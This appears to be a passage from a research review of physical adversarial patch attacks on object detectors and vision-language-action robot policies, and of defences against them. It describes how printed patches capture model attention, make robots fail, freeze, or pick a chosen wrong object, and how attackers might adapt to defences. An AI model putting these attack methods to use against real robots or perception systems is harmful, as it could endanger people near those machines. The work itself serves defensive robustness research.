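Shrestha and colleagues also printed the sticker with the measured colours, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without it. They scaled the distances to imitate a drone's height. In all 21 pairs within the simulated height range, a detector found the vehicle both with and without the sticker.

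No successes in 21 attempts doesn't mean a success rate of zero. The study calculates an upper bound by asking how high the true rate could be if a run of 21 failures still had a 5% chance of occurring:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133

A true rate above 13.3% would therefore make the result quite surprising. Shrestha and colleagues compare the result with a simulated rate of 12.1%. If the printed sticker worked that often, 21 failures in a row would still happen about 7% of the time. The test gives some evidence against a highly effective sticker, but it can't distinguish one that works as simulated from one that doesn't work at all. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that telling these apart would take on the order of 100 pairs.

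Even the 13.3% upper bound may be too low. The formula assumes 21 independent attempts, but the photographs came from only seven camera positions, each under three kinds of light. If the attack tends to succeed or fail on all three photographs from a position together, there were effectively seven attempts, and the upper bound would be about 35%.

A larger test would also need a printed control. Across all simulated views, the detector missed 5.1% of the vehicles with this sticker and 3.4% of those with the unoptimised control. By a standard calculation, reliably telling those rates apart would take roughly 2,000 independent photographs of each sticker. The stickers had worked better on the segmentation models, but those couldn't be tested this way because the one tried gave a usable outline for only 5 of the 24 unaltered photographs.

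Shrestha and colleagues state that the bound applies to small models photographed from nearly overhead, not to full-size vehicles outdoors. Even with that limit, their bounded result is more useful than a success claim without numbers. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports "high attack success rates" for printed patches, but its evidence is a set of example photographs with no count of successes and failures.

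### When the best digital patch is not the best printed one

Printing, lighting and cameras can change which attack works better, as well as how strong it is. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared patches on a car's roof with strips laid around the car. In digital tests, the strips lowered the detector's confidence that it had found an object by 85.5%, compared with 72.6% for the roof patch. In the printed tests, the roof patch did better. For stationary cars in sunlight on a side street, it left 25% and 29% of the original confidence on two cars, while the strips left 43% and 75%.

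Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, and that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb this position, while the roof patch stays fixed to its target. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the placement to test it.

The reversal also depends on the measure of success. Woo and Lee also report the detector's mean average precision, a standard measure of how well it finds the right objects in the right places. It was 56.2% without a patch, 7.5% with the strips and 6.0% with the roof patch, so by that measure the roof patch was already slightly ahead in the digital test. Their finding that simulating weather during optimisation didn't help depends on the measure too. In all three layouts they tried, simulating weather reduced the patches' effect on confidence but lowered the detector's mean average precision further.

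The origin of the printed results is also unclear. The caption of their table cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the digital and printed figures may not come from the same patches. The reversal that Kurakin and colleagues reported in 2016 is better supported, because they photographed prints of the same images they had tested digitally.

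## Printed attacks on working robots

A test on photographs ends once the model has labelled the picture, but a robot then acts on the model's output. Each movement changes the next image and the position the robot has to continue from. Some wrong outputs therefore do no harm, while others start a failure that continues after the attack has stopped.

### How movement absorbs or enlarges an error

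Physical tolerances let a robot succeed despite small errors. A gripper that opens to 8 cm can be 1.5 cm off-centre and still close around a cup 5 cm wide. Many motor controllers also smooth successive commands, which evens out errors that alternate in direction. Ten 1 cm errors that alternate between left and right leave the arm in the right place, whereas ten to the left leave it 10 cm away.

Each new image also lets the robot correct part of the deviation that remains. A simple model shows when that is enough:

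next deviation = k × current deviation + push

The deviation is the robot's distance from its intended path, and the push is the error that the attack adds at each step. The factor k is the fraction of the previous deviation that remains after the robot responds to the new image. With a push of 0.5 cm and k = 0.8, the deviation settles at 0.5 / (1 − 0.8) = 2.5 cm. If the task tolerates 3 cm, the robot succeeds even though every movement is wrong. With k = 1.1, the deviation reaches about 8 cm after ten steps and keeps growing even if someone then removes the patch.

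In a real robot, k varies. Knocking over the bowl can move a robot from the first case to the second, which would fit Wu and colleagues' finding that robots often failed after the patch was gone. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) makes the same point about robots that steer by camera, showing that a large change in the network's output need not cause a failure, while a series of small changes can.

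A robot that recovers from errors may still lose time. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Xiaofei Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) scored both failure and delay in the LIBERO simulator. Their patch, made using 30 images, caused OpenVLA to fail 81.0% of attempts. Their combined score implies that in the attempts OpenVLA completed, the delay used up more than 40% of the spare time on average. A test that counts only failures would not measure this delay.

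A camera on the robot's wrist has a viewpoint that changes with every movement. An object looks about eight times as wide when the camera moves from 80 cm away to 10 cm away. *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects attacks by optimising a flat patch and a patterned three-dimensional object, in the same simulated setting, to draw the gripper towards them. When the camera started within 10° of face-on, the patch succeeded in 73.0% of episodes and the object in 78.0%. When it started more than 70° from face-on, the success rates were 10.6% and 34.2%.

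An attack can also stop working because the robot turns away from it. When Lee and colleagues optimised the pattern only to make the movements wrong, the robot missed its goal in 15.2% of simulated episodes. When they optimised it to attract the gripper, the robot missed its goal in 81.8%. They explain that undirected errors soon move the object out of the camera's view and the robot recovers, whereas a robot that approaches the object keeps it in view. This is plausible, but the first pattern also changed the movements much less on average (by 0.04, against 0.45 for the second). The smaller change could be a result of the object leaving the view, or the optimisation could have produced only a weak pattern.

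An attack works better when it is optimised for the positions the robot reaches while under attack. Ye and colleagues tested this in TRACO, their method for redirecting a robot to another task, by varying only the positions used for optimisation. Whole-image changes redirected one simulated model in 43.6% of attempts when optimised on positions recorded in advance, and in 58.4% when optimised on positions the robot reached under the current change. Adding positions from earlier rounds lowered the rate to 36.4%, probably because the robot no longer reached many of them.

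### Robots that fail with a print in view

The table lists tests in which researchers put a printed patch or a patterned object in front of a real robot's camera and counted how often the robot still completed its task. A dash means the paper's main text gives no number.

| Study and test | Attacker's access | Trials | Success without attack | Success with attack | Matched control | Success with attack in simulation |
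|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taowen Wang and colleagues, several tasks | Not stated | 100 | Chose tasks the model could do | About 57% | In simulation | 0–29% |
| Xiaofei Wang and colleagues, bottle into pot | Gradients and attention maps | 50 | 72% | 12% | None | 19% |
| Xiaofei Wang and colleagues, toy tiger between bowls | Gradients and attention maps | 50 | 58% | 8% | None | 19% |
| Lee and colleagues, reaching for a soup can | Full | 60 | — | 25% | None | 15–19% |
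| Lee and colleagues, reaching for a cube | Full | 60 | — | 38% | None | 15–17% |
| Chen and colleagues, objects with printed textures | Full | 100 per task | — | 32–33% | In simulation | 12–31% |

The first row is the UR10e test from the 2025 ICCV paper. The table omits the SO-101 trials of the TAPDreamer patch because it isn't clear that anyone printed it. Only the simulated figures from Lee and colleagues cover the same tasks as the robot trials, so the last column is a rough comparison for the other studies.

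Xiaofei Wang and colleagues report the clearest before-and-after figures. Their attacker sees only the start of a task and must then use one fixed patch. This restriction weakens the attack in simulation, where the patch made OpenVLA fail 81.0% of attempts when the attacker had 30 images, but 58.7% with only 10. Under the 30-image limit, the action-discrepancy attack that had made OpenVLA fail every time caused about 59% of attempts to fail, although the team also restricted every attack to 50 optimisation steps.

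For the robot trials, they mounted an 18-centimetre print on a rigid support, roughly facing an overhead camera, and ran OpenVLA on an industrial arm. Success fell by 60 percentage points on one task and 50 on the other. With 50 trials per condition, these drops are far too large to be chance. Neither the camera nor the print moved, so the trials don't cover the steep and changing angles that weakened flat patches in Lee and colleagues' simulations.

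The trials also don't separate the effect of the optimised pattern from that of simply having a large print present, because the researchers never tried a random pattern. The difference could matter, since unoptimised images raised failure rates in other studies. In simulations by Taowen Wang and colleagues, a patch with random content raised OpenVLA's failure rate by about 5 points. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) found an increase of 16 points with an ordinary, unoptimised picture.

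The effect of an ordinary patch can be larger still for other models. Yiqian Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, placed patches in LIBERO as flat objects, which the simulator rendered with the right perspective and hid behind anything in front of them. These are the average success rates over 400 episodes per model and condition. The optimised patch was made with access to FastWAM only:

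| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.25% | 26.0% |

The random patch alone accounts for 33 of the 63 points lost on FastWAM, but only 7 of the 62 lost on LaWAM. The effect of distraction therefore varies too much between models to correct a robot result by subtracting a standard amount. Still, if a random print had hurt OpenVLA as much as it hurt FastWAM, the optimised pattern would account for about 27 of the points lost on the first of Xiaofei Wang and colleagues' tasks and 17 on the second.

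Location can matter as much as content. When Yiqian Liu and colleagues moved the same optimised patch to three other places on the table, FastWAM's success rate rose from 32.5% to between 73% and 86%. The random patch in the original place had done more damage than that. An evaluation that tries only one position could therefore make a model look either much safer or much more fragile than it is. (Yiqian Liu and colleagues also printed two optimised patches and report that both disrupted a real robot. The numbers are in a supplement.)

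Surprisingly, the printed patches of Xiaofei Wang and colleagues did at least as much damage as their simulated ones. The robot failed 88% and 92% of its attempts, compared with 81.0% in simulation. This may be partly because OpenVLA was already less reliable on the real arm, where it failed 28% and 42% of attempts without a patch, so a smaller disturbance was enough to make it fail. In simulation, blur and JPEG compression hardly weakened the patch, with average failure rates of 80.2% and 79.2%, so the camera may also have removed little of the pattern. There was no random print for comparison, however, so it is unclear how much of the extra damage came from distraction.

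### Patterned objects

Attaching the pattern to an object helps the attack work as the viewpoint changes. Lee and colleagues placed patterned cubes and cylinders in front of a Fetch robot with a wrist camera. The robot's policy was a small network that had learned only to reach for a given target, not a VLA. In the scene with the soup can, the robot missed its target in 73% and 77% of trials, within 8 percentage points of the simulated rates. In the scene with the cube, it missed in 60% and 63%, 22 to 23 points below the simulated rates.

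The researchers blame the gaps on lighting, shadows and print quality, but did not test which of these mattered. Another result suggests that lighting matters. The miss rate fell to 50% in both scenes when a monitor cast changing light on them, but stayed at 60% or more under constant dim or bright light. The robot also missed its target in 50% to 60% of trials when the researchers moved the patterned object during the task or hid 40% to 70% of it.

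In simulation, Lee and colleagues used only starting positions from which the policy succeeded without the attack. They do not report how often the real robot succeeded without the attack, so the real-robot results do not separate ordinary failures from those the pattern caused.

In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the pattern on the objects a VLA has to handle. A standard simulator can't compute how a change to an object's surface would affect the image, so they rendered the object in separate software that can, then inserted it into the simulated scene. In simulation, these surfaces raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 24.1% to 88.1%, compared with 31.1% for random noise on the same objects. Making the objects plain red, green, blue or yellow had similarly small effects.

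For the robot trials, they 3D-printed the altered objects and used a Franka arm with a single camera. They also varied the position, and the failure rates covered these ranges:

| Attack | Failure on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Flat patch | 40.8–50.8% |
| Flat patch made with EOT | 49.8–56.6% |
| Patterned object | 66.8–67.6% |

The patterned objects did more damage than the flat patches and were less sensitive to position. Optimising the flat patch over many viewing conditions closed part of the gap. But the flat patches were made with the older method of Taowen Wang and colleagues, so the comparison varied the method as well as the shape. The simulated comparison by Lee and colleagues is better evidence that shape matters, because they optimised the flat patch and the object in the same way.

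Even there, an object has the advantage of a larger visible area at steep angles, so the three-dimensional pattern is only part of why it works.

### Making a robot do a chosen act

A robot that drops a cup has failed at its task, but it may not have done what the attacker wanted. To show that an attack controls the robot, researchers have to name an action in advance and count how often the robot performs it. Papers often use "targeted" more loosely. Chen and colleagues, for example, tested surfaces meant to steer the gripper elsewhere. They report how often the original task failed and how close individual movements came to the ones the attacker intended, but this doesn't show that the robot completed a different task.

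Two of the studies counted chosen acts on real robots:

| Attack | Chosen act | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACO patch | Pick up a watch instead of a toy bee | 8 of 15 | 50.8% |
| Rival patch | Pick up a watch instead of a toy bee | 4 of 15 | 36.0% |
| Patterned object, soup-can scene | Reach for the patterned object | 40 of 60 | 71.6–76.2% |
| Patterned object, cube scene | Reach for the patterned object | 31 of 60 | 72.8–75.4% |

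In the trials by Lee and colleagues, 71 of the 82 misses ended at the patterned object. A clumsy or confused robot would be unlikely to end up there so often, so this is better evidence of control than the miss rate. But reaching for whatever carries the pattern is a simple action, and the attacker can't choose a different one without making a new pattern.

Ye and colleagues tested for a more specific act, picking up a watch when told to pick up a bee. They used a small SO-101 arm and GR00T, a model to which they had full access, and put both printed patches at the same place on a wall. Without a patch, the robot picked up the bee in all 15 trials when told to do so, and the watch in 14 of 15. With the TRACO patch in view and the instruction still naming the bee, the robot picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials. With the rival patch, which they had optimised on fixed recordings, it did so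 in 4 of 15.

The robot experiment didn't include a random print for comparison. This matters less than it would in a test of whether the robot simply fails, because a distracting print would rarely make a robot pick up one particular wrong object. In the simulated patch tests, patches with random content redirected the models in at most 1.6% of attempts.

With so few trials, the observed shares are only rough estimates. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are compatible with the result:

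interval = ( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 8 of 15, the interval is (0.661 ± 0.283) / 1.256, or about 30% to 75%. For 4 of 15, it is about 11% to 52%.

The intervals overlap widely, though that doesn't prove the two rates are equal. If the patches were equally good and the 12 successes fell at random among the 30 trials, a gap of at least four successes in either direction would occur about 26% of the time. The trial therefore doesn't settle which method is stronger. If the true rates were 53% and 27%, a test would need about 50 trials per patch to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

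The same experiment does show that a printed patch can redirect a robot. The robot was redirected in 8 of 15 trials with the patch and in none of 15 without one. If the patch had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 0.2% of the time. Ye and colleagues write that their method's higher rate "suggests" an advantage on real robots. This is reasonable given the simulated results for GR00T, which cover 250 episodes per method, though with other tasks and a fixed patch position.

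Redirection may depend on the user's exact words. In simulation, Ye and colleagues tested patches on a model that writes out its reasoning, then rephrased the instruction without changing the patches. The best patch redirected the robot in 72.8% of attempts with the original wording, but in only 19.6% with a paraphrase. On a related model that doesn't write out its reasoning, the rate with a paraphrase was 12.0%. Rephrasing therefore prevented most of the redirections, although it didn't necessarily restore the user's intended task. Attacks that altered the whole image, tested on other models, were much less sensitive to wording, so this weakness isn't common to all redirection attacks.

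An attacker may also want a robot to stop, but that result is hard to distinguish from an ordinary failure. Han and colleagues instructed a Franka arm to put a slice of bread in a basket, and the arm stopped when they held a printed patch in the camera's view. It resumed when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. A gradual fault in the robot can't easily explain this pattern.

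The sequence doesn't show that the optimised content was responsible, since an ordinary picture in the same place might also have stopped the arm. It is also a demonstration of one task with no count of trials. (The "Physical" columns in the paper's results table are simulator scores, as in the study by Taowen Wang and colleagues.)

The simulated tests have a similar gap. On average, 82.0% of OpenVLA's movements matched the attacker's choice with the optimised patch, compared with 25.0% without any patch. Han and colleagues conclude that the patch's optimised content, rather than the mere presence of a patch, caused the freezing. To support this, they needed to measure the match rate with their unoptimised picture, but they used that picture only to measure failure rates.

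Their attack does reduce the access an attacker needs. One version uses only the movements the model returns for images the attacker submits, without gradients or a surrogate model. In LIBERO, it made OpenVLA fail 79.3% to 86.0% of attempts, depending on the images used to make the patch. At the default setting, it takes about 205,000 queries per patch, so limiting and monitoring queries would make the attack much harder.

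Choosing which part of a task fails requires more control than causing any failure, but less than making the robot perform a chosen action. In tasks with two objects, Yiqian Liu and colleagues positioned their simulated patch to interfere with the second object. In 87% or 90% of the failed episodes, depending on the version of the patch, the robot had already dealt correctly with the first object. The attacker thus had some control over where the task failed, but not over what the robot did instead. This test didn't include a random patch in the same position, which would have shown how much of this control came from the optimised content.

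### Failures that simulation misses

Researchers usually look for harmful inputs in simulation and test the most promising ones on a robot. This saves time and avoids damage, but it misses inputs that are harmless in simulation and harmful in reality. Sohail and colleagues looked for these inputs, as well as ones that are harmful only in simulation, using a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot steered by a neural network from camera images.

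They searched for patterns of small noisy circles that change the steering as much as possible while covering few pixels. To avoid patterns that work on only one image, they tested each candidate on a set of images chosen to represent different driving situations. They also directed the search towards parts of the image with a strong influence on the steering. The median success rate of the resulting patterns was 70.0%, compared with 53.85% for a search without that guidance. They then ran a selection of the patterns on the physical robot and compared the outcomes:

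precision = failures in both / all failures in simulation = 0.95

recall = failures in both / all failures on the robot = 0.67

If 100 patterns made the real robot fail, a simulator with this recall would flag 67 of them and miss 33. With this precision, about four of its roughly 71 flags would be false alarms. A simulated failure is therefore a reliable warning, but a simulated success is much weaker evidence that the real robot will succeed. These rates apply to the selection Sohail and colleagues tested and could differ for another robot or mix of patterns. The patterns are also defined as noise in the image rather than objects in the scene, so the result is more about the general gap between simulation and reality than about printing.

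Even when a pattern makes the robot fail both in simulation and in reality, the failures can happen at different times. Across the patterns, failure times in simulation and on the physical robot had a correlation of 0.617, so patterns that caused early failures in simulation tended to do so in reality, but with many exceptions. Timing matters for safety because early and late failures can happen in quite different places.

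A recall of 0.67 doesn't prove that the simulated camera is at fault. The real robot's wheels may slip or its motors may respond late, so the same wrong steering command has worse consequences. The robot may also fail occasionally when no printed pattern is present, which a simulator can't be expected to predict. Repeated runs without a pattern would reveal those failures, and replaying the real camera images through the network would show whether the steering commands differed from those in simulation.

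The attack studies in the tables cannot show how many prints look harmless in simulation but are dangerous on a real robot. Each study tested an attack on the robot only after it had worked in simulation, and none reports testing a print that had looked harmless there. Their results indicate only how often attacks that work in simulation also work in reality.

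## Defences built on a known mechanism and tested against printed attacks

Knowing why a patch works helps defenders if they can use it to build a robot that keeps working with the patch in view. The explanation backed by the most robot trials concerns the model's attention.

### How a patch can capture attention

When OpenVLA computes a movement, it draws on some regions of the encoded image more than others. It gives every region a match score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Leaving aside the words of the instruction, which compete for the same weight:

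weight of a region = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all regions

Suppose the gripper and the bowl each score 2, while the table and the wall each score 0. The gripper and the bowl together then receive 88% of the weight. If a patch on the wall raises the wall's score to 5, their combined share falls to 9%, although their scores haven't changed.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues call this attention hijacking in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026). To provoke it, they built AGSD, a patch attack optimised to draw the model's attention to the patch and to disturb the encoded image and its match with the instruction. In LIBERO, OpenVLA failed every attempt under AGSD, compared with an average of 49.5% of attempts with a random patch. Attention maps show the model's attention collapsing onto the AGSD patch and staying there.

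Such maps don't prove that the captured attention caused the failures. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, found the same shift with EDPA, an attack that disturbs the encoded image without targeting attention. EDPA also made OpenVLA fail every time. The shift in attention could be how both attacks cause failures, or it could be a side effect of a corrupted encoding.

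### Two ways to retrain the encoder

Xu and colleagues' defence is also called EDPA here, after their attack. It retrains only the image encoder, so that a patched image produces nearly the same numbers as a clean one:

loss = ½ × ( distance between new encoding of clean image and old encoding of clean image )² + ½ × ( distance between new encoding of patched image and old encoding of clean image )²

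The first term keeps the encoder compatible with the rest of the model, and the second trains it to ignore the patch. During training, the patch keeps changing and periodically restarts from random content, so the encoder doesn't learn to resist only one pattern.

Xu and colleagues tested the defence only in simulation. It lowered OpenVLA's average failure rate from 100% to 65.8% under their own attack, and from 46.7% to 27.2% with a random patch. The latter is close to the defended model's 26.8% without any patch.

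SARF, the defence by Jinquan Zhang and colleagues, also changes only the encoder, but it adds a target for attention. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, processes clean images while the model in training, the student, processes disturbed ones. The loss has three parts:

loss = 0.5 × difference in encoded regions + 1.0 × difference in attention + 0.3 × difference in how regions relate to each other

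The attention term compares how teacher and student distribute attention over the image when they compute a movement. The last term focuses on regions that matter for the instruction. SARF adds no computation once the robot is running. In simulation, it cut the average failure rate under AGSD from 100% to 28.6%, compared with a failure rate of 96.6% with the EDPA defence. It barely affected performance when no patch was present.

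### Results on a real arm

Jinquan Zhang and colleagues then tested both defences against a printed AGSD patch on a PiPER, a tabletop robot arm. They ran 300 trials per condition, 100 for each of three tasks, and varied the camera's viewpoint and distance. The table also includes results from *VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026), which tested an extended version of SARF. All figures are success rates.

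| Test | No patch, no defence | Patch, no defence | Patch, EDPA defence | Patch, SARF or its extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARF, pick and place | 79% | 32% | 51% | 74% |
| SARF, open drawer | 71% | 23% | 42% | 63% |
| SARF, stack | 66% | 14% | 29% | 58% |
| SARF, average of three tasks | 72.0% | 23.0% | 40.7% | 65.0% |
| VLAGuard, stack | 66% | 14% | 29% | 61% |
| VLAGuard, average of five tasks | 71.6% | 23.0% | 40.6% | 67.4% |

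SARF recovered 42 of the 49 percentage points lost to the patch, and the EDPA defence recovered about 18. With 300 trials per condition, the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

Two missing controls make the recovery harder to interpret. Neither paper gives a success rate on the robot with a random print, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from ordinary distraction. Neither paper tests the retrained model on the robot without a patch, so retraining might also have changed its normal performance.

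VLAGuard's headline figure of 2,000 physical trials covers five tasks under four conditions, with 100 trials for each combination. Only 500 of the trials tested the new defence, which adds a fourth term to SARF's loss. This term makes the student's attention change from one moment to the next as the teacher's does.

VLAGuard does not independently confirm SARF. Both of its authors also worked on the SARF paper, and both papers use a PiPER arm. The simulated attack results are identical for all three models, although the attack is called AGSD in one paper and VASA in the other. The stacking results also match exactly in the three conditions that the papers share. VLAGuard does add some data, since some other robot results differ. For example, pick and place under attack is 28% in VLAGuard and 32% in the SARF paper.

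The simulated comparisons with the EDPA defence should be treated with caution too. For conditions that Xu and colleagues had already tested, the SARF paper's 20 average failure rates match theirs to the first decimal place, so Jinquan Zhang and colleagues probably took these figures from the earlier paper instead of running the defence again. VLAGuard seems to contain copying errors. It gives the EDPA defence a failure rate of 54.0% on LIBERO's long tasks under the EDPA attack, which is the figure the SARF paper reports for SARF. Xu and colleagues had reported 91.2% for the EDPA defence.

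### Whether the recovery confirms the diagnosis

A defence can work even if the theory behind it is wrong. SARF trains on disturbed images, which might help whether or not attention is the problem. The comparison on the robot can't rule this out, because the defences differ in more than the attention term. Yin and Zhang trained SARF on the kind of patch they used in the test, while the EDPA defence was trained on a different kind.

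The closest thing to a fair comparison is a simulated test in which Jinquan Zhang and colleagues removed parts of SARF's loss. These are OpenVLA's failure rates on LIBERO's spatial suite, with the EDPA defence included for comparison:

| Training | No patch | Random patch | AGSD patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 35.8% | 100% |
| EDPA defence | 17.9% | 19.4% | 90.2% |
| SARF without the attention term | 14.2% | 44.6% | 87.5% |
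| Attention term only | 34.7% | 41.1% | 54.4% |
| Full SARF | 14.4% | 15.0% | 17.0% |

Without the attention term, SARF still pulls the encoding of a disturbed image towards that of a clean one, yet it hardly protects against AGSD. So training on patched images is not enough by itself, at least in these two forms. (The 87.5% appears in VLAGuard too, but there it stands beside averages over all four suites. At least one of the papers has probably mislabelled it.)

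The attention term is clearly useful, but that doesn't show that captured attention caused the failures, and some evidence suggests a wider effect. Random patches raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 23.2% to 49.5%, and SARF brought it back to 24.6%. But the attention maps in VLAGuard show that the undefended model still attends to the relevant objects when a random patch is present, and Xu and colleagues also found that attention stayed largely stable with random patches. SARF therefore prevented many failures that apparently didn't involve captured attention.

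SARF also leaves the part of the model that computes the movements unchanged, so it can restore attention only by correcting the encoded image. That correction alone might have restored the movements, with normal attention as a by-product.

Loss of attention to the scene can't fully explain AGSD's effect either. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) prevented OpenVLA from attending directly to the image while it computed movements. Success fell from 75.5% to 44.0% on the spatial suite and from 58.0% to 1.0% on the long tasks. The model could still get visual information through the words of the instruction, which it had already processed together with the image. If AGSD only blocked direct attention to the image, the robot should still have completed a fair share of the spatial tasks. Under AGSD it completed none, so the patch must also supply misleading information or disrupt the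 visual information that reaches the model through the instruction.

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that blocking a route measures how much worse a model gets without it, but not whether the model uses that route in normal operation.

An experiment could separate the explanations better by training several encoders on identical patched images for the same length of time. One would include the attention term, and another would include an equally strong term that corrects the encoded image without using attention. Researchers would then print a new patch designed to attack each model and test it alongside a random print. If the encoder with the attention term still performed better, knowledge of the mechanism would have improved the defence.

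The second would use activation patching to test the cause directly, without retraining. Researchers would restore only the original model's attention on an image containing the adversarial patch, then impose the attacked attention on a clean image. On a real robot, they could get matching images by holding the arm still and photographing the scene with and without the printed patch.

This is technically feasible. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* describes interventions on π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.7, immediately after the attention step in each layer, which separates attention's contribution from that of later processing. Those experiments used altered instructions. The restoration test on the TAPDreamer patch used an image attack, but it restored attention only inside the encoder.

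### A rival diagnosis: the robot's own arm

In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) trace the same failures to how a model encodes the robot's own arm. When they used an action-discrepancy patch, the encoding changed mainly at the patch, which took on features typical of a robot arm. Xu and colleagues had suspected something similar, because an arm appears in nearly all the images these models train on.

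Jiahao Wang and colleagues also added an ordinary picture of a second arm, with no optimised pattern, to the camera image. OpenVLA's average success fell from 68% to 4%. They don't report a control with another object of the same size. The result is also compatible with attention hijacking, since a patch might attract attention because it resembles an arm.

Their defence uses the robot's joint sensors, which a patch can't affect. The joint angles, the arm's known shape and the camera's calibration determine where the arm should appear in the image. The defence compares that area with the regions whose encoding looks arm-like:

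discrepancy = √( sum over regions of [ arm-likeness weight × ( distance to the expected arm area )² ] )

When the discrepancy is too large, the defence finds the regions responsible and stops the encoder from attending to them. It needs no retraining, so training on patched images can't explain its success.

A WidowX arm running OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with the patch and the defence. The main text doesn't say whether the patch was printed or edited into the camera image. If the defence had no effect, a gap as large as that between 5 and 16 would arise about 0.1% of the time. But hiding a patch should help however the patch affects the model, so this recovery doesn't confirm the diagnosis either.

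Jiahao Wang and colleagues ran a better test from the attacker's side, using simulation to optimise patches that had to leave the encoding of the real arm intact. As they tightened this requirement, the patches did less harm, until they were about as weak as random noise. This supports the diagnosis, but any strict extra requirement might weaken an attack. A matched control would have preserved the encoding of an equally large part of the background instead.

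Knowledge of attention can also help to locate a patch. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for regions that attract persistent attention which the arm's position doesn't explain. It tries several ways of covering or repairing each region and chooses between them partly by how much attention the region loses. In simulation, this raised OpenVLA's success rate under an action-discrepancy patch from 0% to 52.9%. PAD, an older method that looks for suspicious areas in the picture without using the robot's model, took more than four times as long per movement but reached 40.8%, so most of the recovery was possible without knowledge of the model's internals.

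The repairs can also make the robot fail more often. A patch with the same pixels in shuffled order did no harm to the undefended robot, which succeeded in 69.6% of attempts, but success fell to 61.3% with RECLAIM running.

### Attackers who know about the defence

A patch made for the original model may fail against a retrained one simply because the model has changed. Once a defence is public, an attacker can compute a new patch against the defended model or attack a part of it that the defence doesn't protect, and a test that reuses the old patch measures neither risk.

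Jinquan Zhang and colleagues recomputed AGSD against the SARF model in simulation, and the 28.6% failure rate comes from that harder test. On the robot, however, they tested SARF against the same print as the undefended model. Yin and Zhang also recomputed their patch in simulation, but don't make clear whether they did so for the robot trials.

Even the simulated tests may be too easy. Both kept the original attack objective, with its emphasis on attention, which the defences train the model to resist. On LIBERO's object suite, the patch recomputed against VLAGuard's defence caused 12.8% of attempts to fail, compared with 12.4% for a random patch and 13.5% for an EDPA patch. An attack with full access to the defended model should normally beat a patch from a different attack, so the search may have been too weak. Carlini and colleagues recommend loosening the attack's limits until it succeeds,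 but neither paper reports doing this.

Xu and colleagues don't report recomputing patches against their finished encoder, and Jiayou Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM only with patches made in advance. Jiahao Wang and colleagues gave a simulated attacker full knowledge of their detector. Patches that evaded it lost most of their effect, but they all came from one attack objective on one LIBERO suite. The researchers acknowledge that an attack on how the model encodes the task's objects could leave the arm's encoding intact and escape detection.

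*CertVLA* avoids this problem because its guarantee of consistent movements covers any patch within the size limit. The defence requires many extra runs of the model on masked images, and consistent movements don't by themselves ensure that the robot completes its task. In a test of ten trials per condition on a real Piper arm, π0.5 succeeded nine times without a patch, four times with one, and six times with the patch and the defence. Only three of those six successes had the guarantee at every step, and the rise from four to six could easily be due to chance.

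## The argument for studying the mechanism first

The work on SARF began with an explanation of how a patch captures a robot's attention and ended with a printed patch in front of a real robot arm. Many other studies start with a similar explanation but never print anything. One possible justification for stopping there is that a physical attack involves too many factors for researchers to learn much from it until they know what the attack does inside the model.

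### Where the argument comes from

Papers on robots seldom give reasons for leaving physical tests until later. Most only state the limits of their scope. Trinh and colleagues leave physical transfer to future work, and Pan and colleagues consider tests on real robots necessary before anyone makes broad claims. *BadWAM* (2026), which studies an attacker who intercepts and replaces camera data, doesn't claim that its changes would work as physical patterns. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which presents the ADVLA attack, assumes an attacker who can't interact with the physical environment.

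The nearest thing to an outright defence of studying the mechanism first is a footnote by Ian Goodfellow in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). The paper argues that most research on small changes to images has little to do with security. Goodfellow, a co-author, adds that this work can still be useful basic research if it reveals how deep networks work, and that it may matter for security later. Carlini (2021) takes a similar position in a set of slides, though neither he nor Goodfellow says that physical tests should wait. Carlini urges researchers to attack real systems, but also writes about defences, "I care that we learn something new".

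The full argument is therefore a reconstruction. It has five premises:

1. **Isolation:** only a digital test can change one factor and keep everything else the same.
2. **Shared pathway:** whatever the camera records reaches the robot's movements through the encoder, so digital attacks on the encoder reveal how printed ones work.
3. **Cost and safety:** digital tests are cheaper and can't hurt anyone.
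4. **Interpretation:** when a print has no effect, researchers who don't know the mechanism can't distinguish a robust model from a bad print.
5. **Bounding:** digital results show the worst that a physical attack could do.

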